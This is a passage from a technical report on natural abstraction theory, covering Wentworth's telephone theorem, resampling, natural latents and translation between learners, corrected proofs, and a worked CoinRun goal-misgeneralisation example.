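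Yet no step has an exact constraint that carries any of this information. The bit can flip at any step, so only constants are guaranteed to be equal in neighbouring layers, and constants carry no information. The summary P(M₁ | Mₙ) converges, but it changes at every step because the observer becomes slightly less confident. The probability that it is exactly equal in two neighbouring layers is therefore always zero.

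Information survives in this chain because the constraint gets closer to exact at each step. Neighbouring bits agree with probability 7/8, then 15/16, then 31/32. Wentworth knew that constraints need to be exact only in the limit, and he discussed this at length as a "big loophole", but his later summary of the theorem left out the qualification.

His own example of the loophole uses string. Someone cuts two copies of a piece of string and throws the original away, then cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Suppose each cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After ten rounds, the error in any one string has a standard deviation of about 3.2 mm, and it keeps growing. The average length of a layer does much better. Its error has a standard deviation of

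√(1 − 1/2ⁿ) mm,

which never exceeds 1 mm. Between the tenth and eleventh layers, the average typically changes by only about 0.02 mm. No two layers need have exactly the same average, but the average still carries information about the original string indefinitely, because so many strings record the same length.

Wentworth suspected that all constraints that become exact only in the limit involve averaging of this kind. The bit with shrinking flip probabilities involves no averaging, so it is a counterexample, though an artificial one.

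### The size of the summary

Wentworth (2022) extended the telephone theorem in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. He thought the extension meant that abstractability was "now basically proven", as long as the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. Abstractability is the claim that a small summary of a system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. He also noted that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary.

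Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim is specifically about low dimension. The telephone theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If every player copies a million-bit message perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary contains a million bits at any distance. Even a short message can have an unwieldy summary. A 20-bit message has 1,048,576 possible values, and P(M₁ | Mₙ) gives a probability for each. The symbol fₙ makes the summary look more like a single interpretable quantity than it is.

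Wentworth largely accepted the criticism and said he had been overexcited. He had assumed from physics that there would be few deterministic constraints in practice, as in a box of gas, but he conceded that this was arguably not true in general. The evidence that the world has small summaries therefore comes from examples such as the gas and the gear, as it did before the theorem.

The size also matters in practice, because Wentworth wanted a program that could find the natural abstractions in a detailed simulation. Working directly with probabilities would be infeasible. If a chunk of a chair consists of 50 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, the chunk has 10⁵⁰ possible states, and the program would need a probability for each one, given the state of some other chunk. Wentworth was excited about the theorem mainly because it suggested looking for constraints instead, which involves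 solving equations and optimising rather than integrating over huge numbers of variables.

Such a search might well be easier, but a search for exact constraints alone would miss the average length of the strings. The theorem also gives no general method for finding quantities like temperature or average length. It guarantees only that the observer's probabilities converge.

### Finite distances

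Suppose noise flips a bit with probability 0.001 at each step instead of 0.1. After ten steps, the bit still carries 0.92 bits of information, compared with 0.008 at the higher noise rate. After a thousand steps, it carries only about 0.013. The theorem concerns the limit, where neither bit carries any information, but a learner ten steps away would find the less noisy bit far more useful.

Real learners are always at some finite distance, and Chan, Lang and Jenner consider this a serious gap. The proof does imply that if a chain of 100 steps starts with one bit, at least one step must lose no more than 0.01 bits. But it doesn't show which step that is, or whether the information will hold steady for long enough to be useful.

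One proposal is to look for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which the amount of information hardly changes. If a message contains both of these bits, its information falls from 2 bits to about 0.93 in the first ten steps, but only to 0.86 in the next ten. Over that second stretch, the more reliable bit is a good summary of the whole message. It is an open question whether the real world has clear plateaus like this or one level of detail fades smoothly into the next, and the answer affects how far abstractions can be discrete. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite distances and said this had become a major focus of his work.

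### Which direction is far away?

The summary also depends on which blankets one chooses. Suppose a machine has two internal bits, A and B, and two cables. The east cable copies A perfectly but adds noise to B at every step, and the west cable does the opposite. Far to the east only A survives, and far to the west only B does. Blankets that surround the whole machine cross both cables, so they preserve both bits. The theorem applies to each of these chains, so it doesn't determine which summary is *the* abstraction of the machine. The house with two antennas raised the same problem. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth tries to solve it by using redundancy to define the summary, which doesn't require choosing a direction first.

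The comment that described the mathematics as close to tautological raises a related problem. In the theorem, the thing to be predicted, M₁, stays fixed while the observer moves away from it, which shows what a distant layer still reveals about a gear. To form an abstraction of the gear, a learner must instead decide which facts about the gear will help it predict many different distant things. If each of those things depends on a different fact, the learner may not be able to discard much.

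The theorem does not refer to a learner. Wentworth considers this a strength because it makes information at a distance a property of the universe, like the conservation of energy. Aliens with a very different way of doing physics would still have to respect energy conservation, at least implicitly, to make accurate predictions.

But the information that reaches a learner is only an upper limit on what it can know, and usually a loose one. Every detail that reaches a person's eyes counts as information at a distance, but people remember and use very little of it. Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard a message is to decode. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way keeps all its information, but the next player can't read it.

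Even when the information is easy to read, the theorem does not determine which part of it a learner will use. In CoinRun, the agent could see the positions of both the coin and the end of the level on the same screen.

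## Resampling and redundant information

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* aims to define a summary without first choosing a direction. Wentworth starts by observing that people can learn about pencils in many different places. Someone who takes one pencil apart finds graphite inside wood, and can then predict what is inside most other pencils. Information like this is redundant, because if any one source were lost, people could still learn almost all of it from the others.

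To make the idea precise, he imagines a collection of genomes from randomly chosen people. A geneticist deletes one genome and tries to reconstruct it from the rest. At most positions the other genomes are identical, so she can fill those in with near certainty. Where 10% of the others carry some mutation, she can only assign it to the new genome at random, with a probability of about 10%. She then repeats this with another genome. Once she has replaced every genome several times, the common sequence is intact and the mutation is about as common as before, but she can no longer tell who originally carried it.

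In general, let X₁, ..., Xₙ be the parts of a system, with a joint probability distribution P. Resampling works as follows:

1. Pick one part, Xᵢ, at random and throw away its value.
2. Draw a new value for it from P(Xᵢ | all the other parts).
3. Repeat many times.

The redundant information is the information about the starting state X⁰ that remains in X^∞, the state after arbitrarily many redraws. Its amount is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞).

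Statisticians call almost the same procedure Gibbs sampling, although they usually redraw the variables in a fixed order. They use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, so they want the influence of the starting state to fade quickly. Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting state that is slow to disappear.

### Ten patches and a shared bit

Suppose ten patches of metal each hold two bits. One bit is the same in every patch, like the direction a gear is turning, and the other is set by a separate coin flip for each patch. The whole system contains eleven bits of information, one shared and ten private.

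When we redraw a patch, any of the other nine reveals the shared bit, so the new patch keeps it. The other patches carry no information about the private bit, so a fresh coin flip replaces it. Reaching every patch takes about 29 random redraws on average. By then all the original private bits are gone, and the final state reveals only the shared bit out of the original eleven.

Now suppose each patch shows the shared bit correctly only 90% of the time, with independent errors, and nine of the ten patches start by showing 1. Most redraws leave the majority in place because the other patches make 1 much more likely than 0. But after about 1,140 redraws on average, enough errors coincide to split the patches five to five. 0 and 1 are then equally likely to become the next majority, so the system no longer holds any information about the original one.

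The same thing happens in any finite system where every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Resampling can then lead from any state to any other, so in the long run the starting point makes no difference. Taken literally, the definition implies that such a system has no redundant information. The first version of the example has redundant information only because its patches must all have the same value for the shared bit.

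Larger systems retain information for longer. With twenty patches, eighteen of which start at 1, the average wait for a tie rises to about 246,000 redraws. After 10,000 redraws, the ten-patch system has almost certainly lost the information about its original majority, while the twenty-patch system very probably still has the majority it started with.

Wentworth therefore considered infinitely large systems, but the result depends on the order of the limits. The shared bit survives any number of redraws if the number of patches goes to infinity first, but nothing survives if the number of redraws does. The two could also grow together at some fixed rate. Wentworth did not decide which approach to use and hoped that a mathematician would resolve the question later. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that no mathematician had yet done so.

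One of his own examples shows why the rate matters. Suppose we measure a stick 10,000 times, with a standard error of 1 mm each time and no prior idea of its length. Redrawing the length given the measurements moves it about 0.01 mm from their average. Redrawing all the measurements given the new length moves their average by about another 0.01 mm. These shifts add up to a random walk of roughly 0.14 mm after 100 rounds and 14 mm after a million. The number of rounds it takes to lose the original information grows in proportion to the number of measurements here, but exponentially with the number of patches in the noisy-patch example.

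In practice, Wentworth suggests counting information as abstract if resampling takes a very long time to destroy it. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how long is long enough. A reader of the essay also pointed out that a system infinite from the start may conserve an infinite amount of information. For example, an infinite row of gears would have an infinite list of speeds. As with the telephone theorem, the mathematics does not guarantee a small summary.

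### Whose probabilities?

Resampling requires a probability distribution, and the same reader worried that the results therefore depend on the observer. An observer who knows that several patches belong to one gear will resample a patch's speed to match the others. One who thinks the patches are separate pieces of metal might give it any speed, and the gear's rotation would then not count as redundant information.

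In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth described his distribution as a "God's eye" model of the whole world. He expected an agent inside that world to be able to usefully measure only its natural abstractions. If so, different observers should end up with similar summaries, but this is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis was supposed to establish.

A distribution shift can also change which information is redundant. In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin is always next to the wall at the far right, so resampling its position given the rest of the level puts it back in the same place. Once the coin can be anywhere, its position can no longer be inferred from the rest of the level, and resampling it once loses that information.

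### From the telephone theorem to redundancy

Wentworth argues that information which travels far through a system must also survive resampling. The telephone theorem concerns nested layers that do not overlap. If a quantity reaches the distant layers because every layer determines it exactly, it is stored separately in each one. Redrawing one variable can change at most one layer. The variable's new value must be consistent with the other layers, which still determine the quantity, so the quantity stays the same.

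Let F stand for everything that resampling conserves. If the argument is right, the limiting summary f∞ from the telephone theorem is always a function of F:

f∞ = g(F),

where g depends on the choice of layers but F does not. This would solve the problem of the machine whose east cable preserves bit A and whose west cable preserves bit B. Each cable stores its bit in many places, so resampling conserves both, and F contains them without anyone having to choose a direction.

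Chan, Lang and Jenner restate this argument as an informal theorem. They had not formalised the proof and were not sure that it could be formalised. Besides the undefined limit, the argument has a difficulty with constraints that become exact only far away, as in the telephone chain where each player was more careful than the last. A redraw can slightly disturb the information these constraints carry, so a full proof would have to show that the disturbances do not accumulate.

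### The faulty proof

Wentworth also claimed that distant parts of a system are independent given F. For example, someone who knew a gear's rotation speed could learn nothing about the rattling of atoms on one side from the rattling on the other. The claim doesn't follow just because F contains every telephone summary, since extra information can make independent things dependent. Two fair coin flips are independent, but someone who knows whether they match can work out one from the other.

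He used another theorem, the first in the essay, to rule this out. Suppose each part of a system interacts directly only with its neighbours, as the pieces of metal in a gear do. The theorem states that the interactions are still local in this way given F. The telephone argument would then apply with F held fixed. Any information that F left out would have to pass through every layer in between and would be lost on the way.

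The theorem would have been useful in its own right, because it would have let people study one part of a system in detail without first working out the details elsewhere. But Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof sketch was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. He had warned in the essay that the proofs probably contained subtle errors, though he expected that mathematicians could repair them.

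A weaker statement is easy to prove. Suppose that in each round we redraw only variables that are not neighbours, using the values of their neighbours. Influence then spreads by at most one link per round. After T rounds, no single redraw can have affected two parts that are more than 2T links apart, so those parts are independent given the starting state. This result is exact and needs no infinite limit. But the starting state includes all the detail that an abstraction is supposed to discard, so we still have to reduce it to a smaller summary.

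Later work resamples latent variables instead of the observed parts. There have also been problems with proofs in this work. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a theorem published by Lorell and Wentworth was wrong. Lorell (2025) replaced it about two months after its publication, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

### Information stored exactly twice

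Even with a sound proof, the definition would count too much information as redundant. Suppose the ten patches hold five unrelated bits, each written on exactly two patches. Whenever we redraw a patch, its bit is restored from the other copy. All five bits therefore survive forever, and the definition counts all the information in the system as redundant, even though eight of the ten patches reveal nothing about any given bit.

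The genome example has the same problem. If everyone in the collection had an identical twin in it, and the geneticist knew who the twins were, she could restore nearly every rare mutation in a deleted genome. Resampling would then conserve the details of each person as well as the sequence people share.

*Natural Abstractions* proposes redrawing several variables at once, so that only information present in many places survives. If we redraw two randomly chosen patches at a time in the example with five bits, each redraw has a one-in-nine chance of picking both copies of the same bit, which is then lost. All five bits are lost after about 103 such redraws on average. A bit that all ten patches share exactly would survive, because eight copies always remain.

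The repair requires choosing how many variables to redraw together. A bit survives if it has more copies than the number redrawn. For example, a bit with three copies survives redrawing two variables at a time. So many patches record a gear's speed that redrawing any modest number of variables gives the same answer. But when only a few parts record something, the choice determines whether it counts as an abstraction, and there is no agreed principle for choosing.

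Another option is to group the variables into a few large chunks. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where either the first 500 or the last 500 are enough to estimate the bias fairly well. Resampling a whole chunk would erase any bit whose copies were all inside it. But a bit with copies in different chunks would still survive, because each copy could be restored from the other, so which information survives depends on how the variables are grouped.

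### Attempts to compute abstractions

Wentworth wanted a program that could find the abstractions in a detailed simulation. *Computing Natural Abstractions* notes that doing the necessary calculation directly is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Computer scientists believe that counting them is harder than finding one. Such problems may still be manageable in particular cases, but usually only with approximations. Wentworth's first attempt treated every relationship between variables as linear, and it did not work.

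The resampling theorems seemed to offer a better route. If interactions stayed local given F, a program could work on one small neighbourhood at a time. Wentworth also hoped to show that, given F, the remaining details mostly follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and is convenient to compute with. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported a satisfying proof of this and planned to turn it into algorithms. That proof also failed, because it depended on the faulty first theorem. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner there was an 80% chance that the result itself was false.

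Wentworth had meanwhile tried two experiments. In the first, he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Patterns such as gliders, which move across the grid while keeping their shape, seem like obvious candidates for abstractions. Wentworth reported that the attempts "basically did not work". He did not explain why, but the game is a difficult case for resampling one variable at a time. Each step fully determines the next, so redrawing any cell after the first step, given the rest of the game's history, always returns its old value. Almost every detail therefore counts as redundant. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* had already listed deterministic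 computation among its unresolved loopholes.

In the second experiment, Wentworth tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images, and reported that this worked "quite well". He later explained that it was a small network for handwritten digits, and that he had counted the method as a success if it could move anything in the picture in any natural way. He did not write up either experiment in detail, so outsiders cannot judge how much they show.

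In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell used the newer theory of natural latents to try to build an image editor from a standard image generator. They wanted its controls to match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), they spent three to four months on it, taking the easiest shortcut at each step. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as those of his earlier experiment with digits, but the editor was a much more ambitious goal. The pair also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics, but had no notable result by the end of 2024.

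*The Plan − 2025 Update* lists one obstacle to resampling a patch as an open problem: it requires realistic values for everything around the patch. Even with a summary of all the long-range information, Wentworth and Lorell did not know how to generate the details of a small region, because they would first have to generate a realistic boundary for it.

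## Natural latents and translation between learners

Two learners can make identical predictions using different concepts. In the 1970s, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous for theories, which can agree on everything we could observe but share no internal structure. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that would guarantee a translation from one learner's concepts to another's.

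Wentworth and Lorell imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe a system in two parts, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but explain their observations with different latent variables, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out the value of Alice's.

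### Mediation and redundancy

The answer depends on two conditions. Mediation means that the parts are independent of each other for anyone who knows the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Suppose the parts are rolls of a biased die. A run of sixes can lead someone who doesn't know the bias to expect more sixes, but someone who knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones. The bias is therefore a mediator.

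Redundancy means that any one part is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows its colour.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of the rolls is a mediator because it leaves nothing to predict, and a constant is redundant because its value is known without looking at any of the rolls. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, so it must contain everything the parts share and nothing else. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to being a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it precisely, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

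Real examples nearly always satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in each. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the parts still carry about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

These measures work at finite distances, where the telephone theorem was of little use. In the line of players who copied one bit exactly and another with 10% noise, let X₁ be the first message and X₂ the message after 20 steps. The exactly copied bit can be recovered from either message, so its redundancy errors are zero. Its mediation error is the information the two messages still share through the noisy bit, about 0.0001 bits. After one step, it would be 0.53 bits.

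### A mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′ over the same parts.

To see why, suppose someone knows the value of Λ but still thinks the bicycle could be red or green with equal probability. Because Λ is a mediator, two patches of the frame are independent given its value, so they should show different colours half the time. But redundancy requires them to always show the same colour. The only way for two things to be independent and always equal is for both to have just one possible value. Each value of Λ must therefore correspond to a single colour.

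The approximate version simply adds up the errors:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts must therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information.

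Wentworth and Lorell think this could help explain why learners converge. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that cannot rely on any single input should favour redundant information. Both pressures lead towards natural latents. But this argument is intuitive, and the theorem does not show that either pressure is strong enough to produce them.

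### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and Bob may use any mediator. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows because every mediator determines a natural latent. For the "only if" part, Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

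The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything.

The translation goes in only one direction. If Alice thinks about the temperature of a gas and Bob tracks every molecule, his latent determines hers but not the reverse. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be, so it could be impossible to carry out in practice.

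Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with approximate conditions. Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin.

The coin's bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The winning side in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same winner. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. Most of this comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. For those coins, the winner is close to a toss-up, so the uncertainty is about 1 bit.

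The theorem implies that the bias determines the winner to within about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own winner exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors contributes to the bound, which tightens to 0.058 bits.

The winner is not a natural latent, because it's a poor mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads won both times does not explain this.

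### What Alice and Bob must agree on

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observations X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about the rest of the world.

They must also divide the observations into parts in the same way. Suppose two weather stations each have a thermometer and a barometer, both stations always get the same readings, and temperature and pressure are independent. If the parts are the two stations, the natural latent consists of the temperature and the pressure. If the parts are instead the pair of thermometers and the pair of barometers, they share no information, and the natural latent is empty. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't determine the right division.

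Even when Alice and Bob agree on both, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Suppose a dealer secretly chooses a red-backed or a blue-backed pack, shows one player a random card from it, puts the card back, and then shows a second player a random card from the same pack. Each player can tell which pack was chosen from the back of the card, and the cards are independent given the pack, so the pack is an exact natural latent.

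If each card instead has a 1% chance of having the wrong back, any pair of colours is possible, so no informative quantity is certain to be the same for both players and there is no exact natural latent. The pack is still a good approximate natural latent, with zero mediation error and redundancy errors of 0.08 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that most distributions have no exact natural latent, because mediation requires a latent to carry more information about the system than redundancy allows.

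### Tiny mixtures

Real learners never agree exactly on the probabilities, so the theorem would be more useful if approximate agreement were enough. The usual way to measure disagreement between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation drawn from P provides for P over Q. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that if this number is small, the natural latents of the two distributions are similar. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), they reported a counterexample.

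A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, meaning X₂ = X₁, but she assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to it being broken and putting out unrelated random bits. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which seems tiny for a system with million-bit inputs and outputs.

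For Alice, the whole message is a very good natural latent. The message can be recovered from the output unless the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is just as good, because the input and output share no information unless the channel works. So Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. With larger channels, this gap can grow exponentially with the divergence.

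Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how scientists think about a whole field, so perhaps a few bits of evidence *should* be able to change a learner's concepts completely. One reader suggested that a sensible learner would keep separate concepts for the working channel and the broken one, with a probability for each. Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence by ordinary standards, since it can turn near-certainty that the channel works into even odds.

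The counterexample's implications for rare situations are more troubling. Alice's latent is useless whenever the channel is broken, but its average error is tiny because she expects this to happen so rarely. If a distribution shift made broken channels common, the latent would often fail, and she could not have predicted this from the small error she calculated beforehand.

The bound in the central theorem is also an average. If the total error is ε, the error within a kind of situation that has probability p can be as large as ε/p. For example, if the total error is 0.01 bits and a situation makes up 0.1% of training, Bob's latent could leave as much as 10 bits of Alice's undetermined in that situation. The coin flips have a milder version of this problem, since the error averages 0.058 bits but is nearly 1 bit for a coin that is almost fair.

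*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers several remedies, including measuring closeness between distributions differently and defining natural latents relative to a single true distribution that both learners try to approximate. The most developed remedy is to require a particular latent, built by resampling each part of the system given the others. Alice's version usually contains the message but occasionally contains noise, and Bob's is the other way around. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values the latent is likely to take, but they roughly agree on what each value would imply about the channel, to within about 100 bits instead of a million. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for latents of this kind, which they called mediocre and which gets worse in proportion to the number of parts.

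Learners can also require that a latent stay natural as the proportions of a mixture of distributions change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that a latent meeting this requirement is natural over each distribution in the mixture. Alice's million-bit latent would fail it if the mixture contained a sizeable share of broken channels. The question behind the theorem was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

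### Resampling a latent variable

The next difficulty was how to define redundancy. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and vice versa, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like the temperature in this example a stochastic natural latent. Its redundancy errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), the information each observation adds about the latent once the other is known.

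The translation theorem requires the stricter, deterministic kind of natural latent, in which each part reveals the latent itself. In the bathroom, "cold enough to fog the mirror" would qualify. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced this kind and showed that such latents are approximately unique. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof.

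Four months later, they thought they had a proof. They first resampled the latent, drawing a new value Λ′ from its distribution given just one part, P(Λ|X₁). In the bathroom, this means looking at the mirror and picking a temperature at random from those that fit. By construction, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about Λ′ from the person's skin. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) claimed that the other redundancy error was at most nine times as large as the original errors. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) then used this result in a proof of the conjecture.

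The factor of nine came from a geometric argument. KL divergence is not a distance, because going from P to Q through a third distribution can give a smaller total than going directly. But when two distributions give nearly the same probability to every outcome, KL divergence is close to the square of an ordinary distance. Wentworth and Lorell connected the distributions they needed to compare by three steps, each at most √ε long, so the whole path was at most 3√ε long and its square at most 9ε. To justify the approximation, they argued that they could first make all the errors arbitrarily small.

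While working through the proof to improve the bound, Gillen and Harwood found that the shrinking didn't help, because it reduces the probabilities along with the differences between them. For example, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 might become 0.000001 and 0.000002. The difference is much smaller, but one is still twice the other, so the approximation is no better.

They also found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and stronger ones soon followed in which it could grow by an arbitrarily large factor. The early counterexamples put nearly all the probability on a single outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but attributed them to rounding errors. At one point in the investigation, they thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

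The translation theorem still held, since its proof doesn't use resampling. But it was no longer clear that the theorem applied to the bathroom case and others where researchers could find only a stochastic latent.

Lorell's repair, at the end of October 2025, replaced KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

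Its square root is a true distance, so adding up the steps of a path is legitimate. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of the original latent, measured in this way, and ε_med its mediation error. Resampling from X₁ makes the first redundancy error zero, and the other two errors are at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If all three errors start at 0.01, neither of the remaining two can rise above 0.09.

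Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure never exceeds 1 bit, and the two distributions in the channel example are almost 1 bit apart, so they no longer look similar. But a situation that has probability p under both distributions can add at most p bits to the divergence, so the measure is even less sensitive to errors in rare situations than KL divergence is.

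### The conjecture and its limits

The repair left the original conjecture open for KL divergence. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen nearly completed a proof for one special case, two yes-or-no variables that are each "yes" half the time. The proof would show that the best deterministic latent has at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Long computer searches over other small systems found no larger ratio.

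They had hoped to prove the general case with two crude latents that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and works well when the parts are nearly independent. A copy of one part has no mediation error and works well when the parts are nearly identical. But if each part is a string of 200 random bits and only the first 100 match, the constant and the copy each have an error of 100 bits, even though the matching bits are an exact natural latent. A general proof would need a better way to find what the parts share.

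In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a proof of the conjecture for any two variables with finitely many values. The proof-checking program Lean verified it. The deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.0001 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with an error below about 0.18 bits. Others soon used AI models to reduce the constant to 96 and to prove a version for any number of variables. The best possible constant is probably close to 2. Lorell also hoped for a constructive proof, which would show how to find the deterministic latent.

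A better constant would still not make the errors disappear. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small they can be when two people watch the same room through different cameras. Suppose that what they see follows a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If a latent explains everything the two views share, then on average each view must leave at least

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

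bits of it that only the other view can supply. This is the more lenient, stochastic kind of redundancy error, and it approaches half a bit as the views become more alike. It drops to zero only when they are identical. The bias of a die has the same problem. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, pooling them halves the variance of Alice's estimate, which is worth half a bit however long the runs are.

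Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the best compromise keeps every error to about 0.18 bits, and this rises to only 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. An error of that size matters less when the views share more information. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains all of it would have redundancy errors of 0.29 bits. At 0.9999, they share about 6 bits, so an error of 0.21 bits is a small fraction of what they share.

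## Trying to derive a specific prediction

If the theorems about natural latents can predict how goals generalise, they should work for CoinRun, where the outcome is already known. Agents trained with the coin always beside the end wall kept running to the end of the level after the coin was moved. A simplified version of the game is small enough to work through completely. The calculation below uses the definitions of mediation and redundancy but is original to this report, not taken from Wentworth and Lorell or their critics.

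### One latent, two goals

Suppose a level has up to eight columns, and the end wall is equally likely to be in any of them. In training, the coin's column, C, is always the same as the wall's column, W. The two candidate goals are "reach column C" and "reach column W".

Let Λ be the column that the coin and the wall share. Anyone who knows C or W knows Λ, and once Λ is known, C and W have nothing left to reveal about each other:

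H(Λ|C) = H(Λ|W) = I(C;W|Λ) = 0.

The shared column is therefore an exact natural latent. It contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and any other natural latent over C and W must contain the same three bits.

This doesn't distinguish the goals, because the coin's column and the wall's column are both this latent. If Alice thinks about coins and Bob thinks about walls, the translation theorem guarantees a perfect translation between their concepts. That translation works in every training level but fails when the coin is moved.

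The redundancy that makes the shared column a natural latent also causes the problem, because a learner can work out the column from either object and the theorem doesn't determine which one the learner will use. A rule can pick any of the 8 columns as the target for each combination of C and W. Training settles the choice for the 8 combinations in which C and W are equal and leaves the other 56 open, so 8⁵⁶ rules (about 4 × 10⁵⁰) fit the training levels perfectly. "Go to the coin" and "go to the wall" stand out among them only because people already have those concepts.

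Suppose that in the test, the coin's column is random and independent of the wall's. A redundant latent would have to be some function of C that always equals some function of W. But every value of C can occur with every value of W, so both functions must be constant, and the only natural latent over C and W is the empty one. The mathematics therefore gives one concept in training and none in the test, but predicting the goal requires two concepts.

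### Adding a few random levels

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels prevented most of the real agents' misgeneralisation. The table shows the effect of such levels in the simplified game. The coin's column has only a redundancy error, H(C|W), while a constant has only a mediation error, I(C;W).

| Levels with a random coin | Coin and wall coincide | Error of the coin's column (bits) | Error of a constant (bits) |
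|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 3 |
| 2% | 98% | 0.18 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.67 | 2.33 |
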